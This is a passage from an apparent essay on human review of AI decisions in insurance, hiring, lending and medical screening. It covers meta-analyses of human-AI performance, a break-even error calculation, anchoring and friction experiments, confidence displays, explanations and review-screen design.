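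Two more questions cover how the system communicates its confidence and its reasoning. An employer that cannot say how the system communicates its reasoning should not expect its recruiter to justify rejections, because any explanation would be a guess made after the event. Another question, about how serious the consequences of failure are, helps the deployer decide whether it needs someone in a resilience role, ready to switch the tool off.

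The framework's seven worked cases show that its questions can be answered without committing anyone to much. In a case on AI that produces MRI images from less scanning data, the case writer gives the doctor full agency but adds "arguable, though". The writer says false results would be "hugely problematic", so the system probably does not produce them often, although it probably does at times. The writer is unsure whether the system can tell a doctor how confident it is, but thinks it should. These were reasonable notes for a discussion in 2019 about a research project, but a hospital that bought a system based on them would not know whether it needed a corrector.

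The 36 questions also don't cover how often the person corrects the system's mistakes or makes a correct answer wrong. Choosing a corrective role makes sense only if the person corrects more answers than they make wrong.

### Whether review improves decisions

The best-known attempt to find out is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

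People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was concentrated in tasks where participants chose among fixed options, as a claims reviewer does. In tasks where they created something, such as writing, the estimate was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The right comparison depends on what the deployer already uses. An employer that gives its recruiters a new AI tool should compare their performance with the tool to their performance without it, and on average it can expect an improvement. An insurer that already has an automated system and is considering adding doctors should compare the doctors and system together to the system alone.

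The average also hides a large split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
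| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, reviewers are most useful where the AI is weakest, and a deployer that buys a better system may have to rethink what its reviewers do.

The 2024 analysis measures the loss against the AI alone, so the loss would not mean that better AI makes decisions worse, although *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) suggests that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. People who judged hotel reviews with AI were still 14 points more accurate than those who judged them unaided.

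The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since built a version that AI agents update as new experiments appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results for generative AI as of October 2026. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they again did worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Fewer than one in ten results therefore bear on whether to add a reviewer to a working system. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely separate sets of experiments on different technology.

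Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments understate how well people can do. Of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, they found only ten that included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. A typical participant did 30 cases in one session with no practice. Where people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the human-AI combination tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48). Where they received explanations without feedback, it did clearly worse (g = −0.31). No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may account for the difference. But many real reviewers get no feedback either. A recruiter, for example, almost never finds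 out how a rejected applicant would have done.

Results in medicine are more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from combining clinicians and AI, though they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, which found that groups of medical professionals and AI models were more accurate than either alone because they made different mistakes. However, a hospital should not assume that having one person check a machine will bring the same benefit as pooling several opinions.

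Accuracy figures are also a poor guide to whether human reviewers correct bias. Gaudeul and colleagues tested this in 2024 for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In their experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or a fair one. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those who worked with the fair AI made less gender-biased choices, although their own prejudices still affected their decisions. Making the AI fair therefore did more good in this experiment than human oversight did. In interviews, participants said that they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who shares the employer's priorities, and perhaps its prejudices, is poorly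 placed to correct them.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

All these results follow from a simple calculation. Suppose an AI system makes N decisions with two possible outcomes, such as paying or refusing a claim, and reviewers check every one. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate, and f the false override rate, which is the share of the AI's correct outputs that reviewers change.

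1. Without review, there are N × e errors.
2. Reviewers correct a share c of them, which leaves N × e × (1 − c).
3. Reviewers also turn some correct outputs into wrong ones. There are N × (1 − e) correct outputs, so this adds N × (1 − e) × f errors.
4. The total after review is lower than N × e only if the errors corrected in step 2 outnumber the errors added in step 3.

After dividing both sides by N, the condition is:

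c × e > f × (1 − e)

Human review reduces errors only if the catch rate times the AI's error rate exceeds the false override rate times the AI's rate of correct outputs. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) give an equivalent condition for a human-AI pair to beat the AI alone. They call it "corrective overriding" when a person whose own judgement was right rejects a wrong output, and "detrimental overriding" when a person whose judgement was wrong rejects a right one. If the final decision is always the shared answer when the person and the AI agree, the pair beats the AI only when corrective overriding is more frequent than detrimental overriding.

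Consider an insurer that processes 10,000 claims a month. Its reviewers have a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 3%.

| | AI error rate 8% | AI error rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors without review** | 800 | 400 |
| **Errors corrected** | 320 | 160 |
| **Errors added** | 276 | 288 |
| **Errors after review** | 756 | 528 |

When the AI's error rate is 8%, human review reduces errors slightly. At 4%, the same reviewers, performing just as well, increase errors by almost a third, because they have fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions to get wrong. Review breaks even when the AI's error rate is f ÷ (c + f), where c is the share of the AI's mistakes that reviewers correct and f is the share of its correct decisions that they change to wrong ones. In this example, that is about 7%.

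A deployer whose system has crossed that point does not have to dismiss its reviewers. At the 4% error rate, the insurer could make review worthwhile by raising the catch rate above 72% or by cutting the false override rate below about 1.7%, and a better interface or better training might do either. But if reviewers still wrongly changed 3% of correct outputs once the AI's error rate fell below about 2.9%, they would do more harm than good even if they caught every mistake.

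The sum uses a fixed catch rate, which overstates how well people review a very good system. In their analysis of seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which an AI that is much stronger than its users discourages them from correcting it. The insurer's 40% might therefore fall as its system improves. They also found that a person and an AI together can still outperform either alone despite automation bias, provided that they tend to err on different cases. So a deployer choosing between two reviewers should not just pick the one with the higher score, because a less accurate doctor who notices what the system misses may be more useful than a more accurate one who misses the same things.

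#### When some errors do more harm than others

Counting errors assumes that they are all equally bad. If L₁ is the average harm from an error that reviewers correct and L₂ the average harm from one they add, the condition becomes:

c × e × L₁ > f × (1 − e) × L₂

At the 4% error rate, the insurer's reviewers correct 160 errors and add 288, so review would reduce total harm only if a corrected error were more than 1.8 times as harmful as an added one. Reviewers of all 10,000 claims add both kinds of error, paying some claims by mistake and refusing others that the AI had rightly approved. So even if refusing someone treatment is worse than paying a bill by mistake, the corrected errors may not be harmful enough to meet that threshold.

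Suppose that the AI refuses 2,000 claims and approves 8,000, and that its 400 errors consist of 200 wrongful refusals and 200 wrongful payments. Suppose also that a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment. The insurer could review nothing, review everything or review only the refusals:

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Total errors | Harm, in wrongful payments |
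|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No review** | 200 | 200 | 400 | 1,200 |
| **Review every claim** | 354 | 174 | 528 | 1,944 |
| **Review refusals only** | 120 | 254 | 374 | 854 |

Reviewing every claim is the worst choice by a wide margin, because the reviewers wrongly refuse 234 of the 7,800 claims that the AI had correctly approved. Reviewing only the refusals produces the fewest errors and the least harm, and takes a fifth of the work. The AI gets 10% of its refusals wrong, which is above the 7% break-even point, but only 2.5% of its approvals. The figures are invented, and reviewers who know they are seeing only refusals may behave differently. But the example shows why an insurer that wants to avoid wrongful refusals should not assume that more review will reduce them.

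This also affects the result of the Hand formula. If reviewing every claim would increase the expected harm, an insurer is not careless for declining to do so, however little the reviews would cost. The insurer might well be careless, though, if it doesn't review the refusals.

### Dividing the work

In most experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person had the final choice. Only three experiments assigned each of them separate parts of the task in advance. Those three had positive results on average, but three are too few to mean much. In the 2026 update, experiments that divided the work showed better results, whether the comparison was with people alone or with whichever of the person and the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

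Breast screening provides a much stronger test of one way of dividing work between people and AI. In the MASAI trial, researchers led from Lund University in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups between 2021 and 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on high-scoring images.

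Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. The share of women recalled unnecessarily was almost the same (1.5% and 1.4%), and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Extra detections can include slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, those found between screenings. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This result met the trial's criterion for showing that the new arrangement was not meaningfully worse, but it did not establish that the arrangement was better on this measure.

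The trial shows that a deployer can take a second expert away from most cases, keep one on all of them, and lose nothing measurable in safety. Few deployers in any field have evidence this good. But the trial tested only one AI product in one country. It compared the AI arrangement with two radiologists and had no AI-only group, so it cannot show that the radiologists improved on the AI. It also cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

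In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still reviewed every case. A deployer that wants to reduce human review further can send reviewers only some of the decisions, as in the insurer's example, or have them monitor overall figures without reviewing individual decisions.

**Reviewing every case** suits decisions where the AI is often wrong or where a single mistake is catastrophic, and it ensures that everyone affected gets a decision a person has seen. It also gives reviewers the least time per case and the most opportunities to change a correct output to a wrong one.

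**Reviewing selected cases** lets reviewers spend their time where the AI's error rate is above the break-even point. Those cases are hard to find. Choosing them by the system's own confidence score would miss the mistakes it makes confidently, so the insurer would also need to check a random sample of the rest. Leaving cases unreviewed can also have legal consequences, since Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions made without a human reviewer.

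**Monitoring aggregates** means looking for patterns across many decisions. Suppose a change in billing codes causes the insurer's system to refuse 60 vitamin D tests a month instead of 10. If 20 doctors share the work, each sees about three, and probably none notices. The jump is obvious on a monthly chart. Monitoring can also reveal bias, such as the tool ranking women lower on average, which a recruiter cannot see by reading one application at a time. But monitoring doesn't help a patient whose claim the system has already refused, unless someone reopens it.

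A deployer can combine these. The insurer might review all refusals, sample the approvals and put one analyst in charge of the monthly figures. That analyst fills a corrective role without reviewing individual files.

How much of the process the reviewer can influence also matters. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements, using a route planner as an example. In "trivial monitoring", the driver can only accept or reject the one route offered. In an "endpoint action", the driver picks from several routes. In an "involved interaction", the driver and the planner go back and forth over when to travel, where to stop and what to avoid. The paper argues that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety and transparency, though it makes responsibility harder to assign afterwards.

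Their argument comes from the theory of computation and concerns how much a person could influence the result. They explicitly do not assume that the person is right. By the error condition, a reviewer with more points of influence has more chances both to correct the machine and to mislead it. Trivial monitoring may be enough for a resilience role, where the operator only has to stop a system that has gone badly wrong. It would be useless for a recruiter who is supposed to find a good applicant the system has ranked at the bottom of the list.

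### Green's objection

Ben Green would first ask whether the system should be in use at all. He argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that policies requiring human oversight assume without evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also thinks these policies do damage, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the human overseer as the safeguard, and blame the overseer when things go wrong. Wilson and colleagues quote him as saying that these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". They extend the complaint to companies and commentators who use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a product sound safe, which they call humanwashing.

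Green wants institutions, not individual overseers, to be responsible for oversight. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify that use and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

The first half of the objection is well supported. The Joint Research Centre's participants did not stop the discrimination they were there to prevent, and the meta-analyses give no reason to expect that a reviewer will usually improve on a strong system. The demand for evidence is also easier to meet than it sounds. Not every lender can run a trial with 106,000 participants, but any lender can use a pilot to estimate an error rate, a catch rate and a false override rate, and then do the sum. Htin's duty cannot replace a check before deployment, because negligence law would examine the lender's arrangements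 only after somebody had suffered harm, but the duty could make deployers more willing to carry out that check.

A weakness of Green's remedy, though, is that an agency that abandons its algorithm usually goes back to people deciding alone, and in most of the experiments people alone did worse than people with AI. The evidence should therefore also cover the old process. An employer that rejects a ranking tool because its recruiters cannot correct it may be left with untested recruiters who are just as biased.

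Another reply is that some reviewers serve purposes other than accuracy, which a count of the errors they catch would not measure. Crootof and colleagues point out that even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than judges, there could be good reasons for a judge to pass sentence. A defendant may be owed a hearing from another person and an explanation that he or she can dispute. A physician with the power, information and time to make the final decision can fairly be held responsible for it, which gives the patient someone to hold to account.

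This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't excuse giving a person a sham role. A reviewer who cannot see why the system refused a loan can only invent a justification. A doctor who signs a denial without opening the file shows the patient no respect. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two claims about dignity. The strong claim is that a human touch is valuable in itself. The weaker one is that the person makes the process less demeaning by doing something useful, such as considering individual circumstances or hearing an appeal. They find the weaker claim more palatable, and it is easier to check because we can find out whether someone heard the appeal.

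Human review meant to protect dignity and accountability can also reduce accuracy, and the errors often harm the people the reviewer is supposed to respect. At the 4% error rate, having a doctor check all 10,000 claims would cause 128 extra errors a month, many of them refusals of valid claims. The insurer could instead have a doctor speak to each patient who contests a refusal, with the authority to pay the claim. Those patients would have someone who listens to them and answers for the decision, and the claims the system had rightly approved would stay approved.

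## Designing the interface and the order of work

An insurer that wants its doctors to correct wrongful refusals has to decide what they see on the screen, and when. A doctor who sees the system's recommendation first may read the patient's file looking for reasons to agree with it. Reading the file first lets the doctor form an independent view, but the doctor may then hold on to that view even when the system is right.

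### Judging before or after the AI

Htin's example is a judge who records reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score, to stop the score from acting as an anchor, a first figure that pulls later estimates towards it. Judges who use the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for deciding whom to release before trial, see its scores earlier. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports that they receive the scores before or during the hearing. One score rates the risk of a missed hearing and the other the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6.

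Htin cites Natali, Frischmann and Cabitza's *Stimulating Cognitive Engagement in Hybrid Decision-Making* (2024) for the example. It is the preface to a set of workshop papers and contains no experiment or sentencing example.

Experiments in other fields support the worry about anchoring. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people Amazon products with an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews. The summary moved opinions more when people saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same effect whether they came first or second. Participants often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved their estimates towards the AI's whether or not this made them more accurate, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure.

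Wrong AI suggestions mislead inexperienced reviewers more than experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. In a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from the AI strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not influence very experienced ones.

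Even so, making people commit first does not reliably produce better decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it, and clinicians without AI scored 75%. The difference between 85% and 82% could have been chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so there was little to gain from having clinicians form their own views before seeing its opinion. In the heart-sound trial, judging first did not help even when the AI was always wrong.

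People who have committed to an answer tend to keep it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues analysed ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and held firm 80% of the time if it was wrong. In a small analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58).

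Berger and colleagues propose instead that one person and the AI judge each case separately, and that a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie if they disagree. In a simulation that recombined recorded answers, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where the AI was right, but overruled it in only 47% of those where the AI was wrong.

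Their averages translate into the following errors per 100 cases:

| Who settles a disagreement | Errors when the AI is right (21 cases) | Errors when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The first person, after seeing the AI's answer** | 13.9 | 2.6 | 16.5 |
| **A second person who has not seen it** | 6.1 | 6.9 | 13.0 |

The tiebreaker reduces errors overall but lets through more of the AI's mistakes. If following a wrong output does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the first person should decide. In the earlier insurance example, a wrongful refusal did five times as much harm as a wrongful payment. On these figures, an insurer reviewing the AI's refusals should let the first doctor's decision to pay stand. But the 1.8 threshold comes from averages over very different tasks, and the insurer's doctors may behave differently.

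#### Reconciling two answers

Htin's judge also has to reconcile the two views when they differ, which requires two answers to the same question. An eighteen-month sentence cannot be compared directly with a risk score of 5, because a sentence also reflects the seriousness of the crime. The judge would have to record a separate risk estimate on the tool's scale, and the court would have to decide how large a gap triggers the prompt. At the prompt, the judge should explain which facts account for the difference and be free to keep either answer. If only judges who depart from the score have to justify themselves, agreeing with it becomes easier than disagreeing.

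Breast screening in Germany has used software that lets a radiologist read the mammogram first. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the AI rates the images highly suspicious, an alert marks the region and asks the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, in fewer than 1% of examinations, and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

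The radiologists chose when to use the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Their reading was also not fully independent of the software, which tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal before anyone read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on those examinations, compared with 30 seconds on untagged ones.

Language models can also anchor on the reviewer's answer. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answers. In a sample of cases where the model had those answers, its own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it did not have them. A deployer that wants a second opinion should therefore run the model without the reviewer's answer and hide the result until the reviewer has finished.

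### How much friction to add

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion is one kind of friction. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with two others and called all three "cognitive forcing functions". Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

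| Picking the ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |
| **Correct overall** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Friction more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy when it was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Friction seems to have made people more likely to reject the AI's answers, both wrong and correct, so whether it helps depends on how often the AI errs and whether accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

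Participants rated the friction designs as slightly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, but those differences could have been due to chance. The people who most liked and trusted the system did worst when it was wrong. A deployer that chooses between two screens by asking reviewers which they prefer could therefore end up with the one that helps them catch fewer errors.

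Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of friction. On the whole task, including the replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking made significantly more correct decisions when the AI was wrong. The participants were crowd workers judging meals rather than professionals judging cases. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to mental load and reduce performance.

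A 30-second delay on each of 200 cases would add 100 minutes to a reviewer's day, much of it spent on cases where the AI was right. The German alerts are a better model because they interrupt only when the radiologist and the AI disagree about something important. But the alerts cannot catch an error that the radiologist and the AI both make, so a deployer should still have someone look closely at a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

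### Showing uncertainty

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the system's record: of all the outputs marked 90%, nine in ten are right. Reviewers also need the figure to separate right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose that a lender's system assesses 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right. It could display its confidence in three ways:

- **Calibrated but useless:** it shows 90% on every application. The figure is accurate, but the loan officer has no idea where to look.
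- **Calibrated and useful:** it shows 98% on 800 applications and 58% on the other 200. If both figures are accurate, the 200 contain 84 of the 100 errors, and the officer can concentrate on them.
- **Badly calibrated:** it shows 98% on all 1,000. The same 84 errors now look as safe as everything else.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) supports the distinction with an experiment involving 110 people. With the AI's accuracy held at 66%, people made better decisions when its confidence more reliably separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A better display can therefore help even if the system itself does not improve.

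Junior reviewers find it especially hard to challenge an error that an AI presents confidently. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees worried about AI systems that present mistakes with high apparent certainty. Telling people about a language model's uncertainty can reduce their reliance on it, according to the research summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). But a warning that makes people doubt everything also leads them to reject correct answers. When Buçinca and colleagues added a confidence figure to the AI's low-confidence suggestions, people did not do significantly better than with an explanation alone.

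A lender can check the displayed confidence figures by grouping past applications by confidence and comparing each group's figure with the share the system got right. The lender knows the outcomes only of loans it granted, so it can learn little from this check about the people it refused. If the figures are wrong, the lender should ask the developer to correct them and should hide them until then, since they direct attention away from the system's errors. It should repeat the check whenever the model or the mix of applicants changes.

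Htin wants a different display, one that warns when an application falls outside the range of the training data. A system trained on salaried borrowers may report high confidence in its prediction for a freelancer with irregular income, with little basis for that confidence. The lender should therefore test this warning separately by submitting unusual applications and checking whether the warning appears.

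### Whether explanations help

Htin's other required aid is the saliency map, which on a medical image is usually a coloured overlay called a heatmap. It is meant to help a doctor notice when the system is relying on the wrong part of the image. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged the likely causes. Some of the AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

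| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| **Standard AI** | +2.9 points |
| **Standard AI with heatmaps** | +4.4 points |
| **Biased AI** | −11.3 points |
| **Biased AI with heatmaps** | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss from the biased AI (95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better), although they should have made the errors visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

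Heatmaps also added little when the AI was good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

Explanations did help in an experiment with mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced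 the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by arguing that people check the AI when the benefit is worth the effort, and that an explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. The same route written out as "left, up, right" did not help, because following it took too much work. When the researchers coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. In a further study, people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

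This probably accounts for much of the difference from the X-ray study. People can check a highlighted route directly, because a route through a wall must be wrong, whereas a heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the model and leaves the doctor to make the diagnosis. The maze study was also designed so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, which may not be true of real systems. A language model can give a fluent, plausible reason for a wrong answer, and its explanations can increase people's reliance on it.

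In a claims system, an explanation that is easy to check might quote the policy rule and link to the line in the patient's notes that supposedly breaks it. A deployer can also test whether its reviewers use the explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* gave clinicians scrambled explanations in ten cases without telling them. If reviewers make the same decisions when the explanations make no sense, they aren't using the explanations.

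### Reaching the evidence and stopping the system

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes between helping people understand the AI and encouraging them to consider the evidence for themselves. Reviewers can consider the evidence only if they have it. In the Amazon experiment, the customer reviews could displace a first impression left by the AI summary, but the summary could not displace one left by the reviews. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

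A doctor's screen should open on the patient's file, or at least show it in the same window. A doctor who sees only an AI-written summary of the file is checking one AI output against another. A summary can save time on a 200-page record, but each statement in it should link to the original passage, and the doctor should be able to search the rest of the record.

Experts have also helped design review screens. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear account of their task, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact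 with other reviewers and the AI.

The participants then drew their own interfaces on paper, but the workshops did not test whether these would help anyone find more errors. Some participants had liked concentrating on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which may not be the answers that contain the errors. The workshops are a good source of designs to try and may show why reviewers give up, but they cannot establish which design to use.

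Reviewers also need two separate controls, one to overrule a single output and one to stop the system. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for both in high-risk systems. Overruling an output should take no more clicks than accepting it. The deployer has to decide in advance what happens to waiting cases when the system is stopped. At an insurer, for example, undecided claims should go to staff, and no refusal letter should go out just because a deadline passed. The screen should also show that the system has stopped, so reviewers don't assume it is still checking.

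### Required features or a tested result

The evidence does not support Htin's claim that deploying an opaque system in a high-stakes setting without uncertainty displays and saliency heatmaps is a breach in itself. Heatmaps made little difference in the two medical studies, and a confidence figure helps only if it separates right outputs from wrong ones. Under the Hand formula, leaving out a heatmap that doctors do not use is not negligent, because it would not have reduced the expected harm. Htin's rule could also protect a bad deployer, who could install a heatmap that does not help doctors find errors and then cite it as a defense in court.

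A rule requiring specific features has some advantages over testing. A deployer can tell in advance whether it complies, and a claimant can prove a missing feature with a screenshot. Testing also costs money, and a small lender may have too few cases to measure a catch rate precisely. But the lender could start with someone else's results from similar reviewers and applications, then add a small trial of its own, which would still be better evidence than a list of features.

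A reviewer cannot correct errors without access to the primary evidence and the ability to overrule the output. A court would therefore not need an experiment to require both of a deployer that claims its reviewers correct errors. For every other design choice, the better rule is to make the deployer show that its chosen arrangement works with its own reviewers and cases.

### What to configure, demand and refuse

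Deployers often buy a finished product, so they can make some of these choices only if the developer has allowed for them. Settings that look purely technical can matter too. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye screening, suggests treating the threshold at which the AI flags a case as part of the workflow. A more sensitive setting may suit specialists who rarely flag anything themselves, while a more specific one may be better when false alarms are the main concern.

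| Choice | What the deployer can configure | What it must demand when buying |
|---|---|---|
| **Order** | Whether reviewers answer first and who settles disagreements | A way to hide outputs, with a record of the answer before and after |
| **Friction** | Which cases trigger an extra step | Adjustable alerts and thresholds |
| **Uncertainty** | Whether to show a figure, a warning or neither | Confidence data for each output, and permission to check them on its own cases |
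| **Explanations** | Which explanations appear, and when | Links from each reason to the evidence behind it |
| **Evidence and control** | Where the file appears and where stopped cases go | Access to the inputs, a way to overrule each output and a working stop control |

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) gives clinicians seven questions to ask about an AI tool, including whether the developer tested it on similar patients, how well calibrated it is, what happens when it is wrong and who is accountable. These are good questions for other buyers too, but most concern the model, so a lender should also ask for results from people using the actual screen. The contract should require notice of updates, since a new version may change the confidence figures or the explanations.

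A deployer that needs reviewers to correct errors should decline a product if they cannot reach the evidence or overrule a single output. It should also decline if the developer will not allow a trial on the deployer's own cases. A missing heatmap is no reason to walk away. If the trial shows that reviewers add more harm than they remove under every available arrangement, the deployer could still use the system, but only where it is safe enough without them. (Whether the developer should pay for harm that a bad design causes is a separate question.)

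### One review screen, before and after

Consider an insurer's system that recommends refusing a vitamin D test.

**Before.** The doctor opens a list of 50 claims. Each row has a patient number, a billing code, a confidence figure of 98% and a box marked "refuse", already ticked. The patients' files are in another program with its own login. One button signs all 50 refusals. To pay a claim, the doctor has to open a form, choose a reason from a menu and type an explanation.

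After the redesign, the doctor opens one claim and sees the patient's notes, earlier test results and the policy's rule on vitamin D tests. The system has already made its recommendation, but the screen hides it. The queue includes some claims the system approved, so the doctor can't assume it recommended refusing them all. The doctor chooses to pay, refuse or ask for more information, and types a line explaining why.

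The recommendation then appears, with the rule the system applied and a link to the diagnosis it relied on. The screen shows no confidence figure, because the insurer found that the system gave 98% for right and wrong refusals alike. The system had matched the test against one diagnosis code and missed a note about persistent bone pain. The doctor had found the note and chosen to pay, so one click confirms the payment. If a doctor wants to refuse a claim that the system approved, the insurer still pays it unless a second doctor, who has seen neither answer, also refuses. Another button pauses all refusals under that billing code and sends the waiting claims to doctors.

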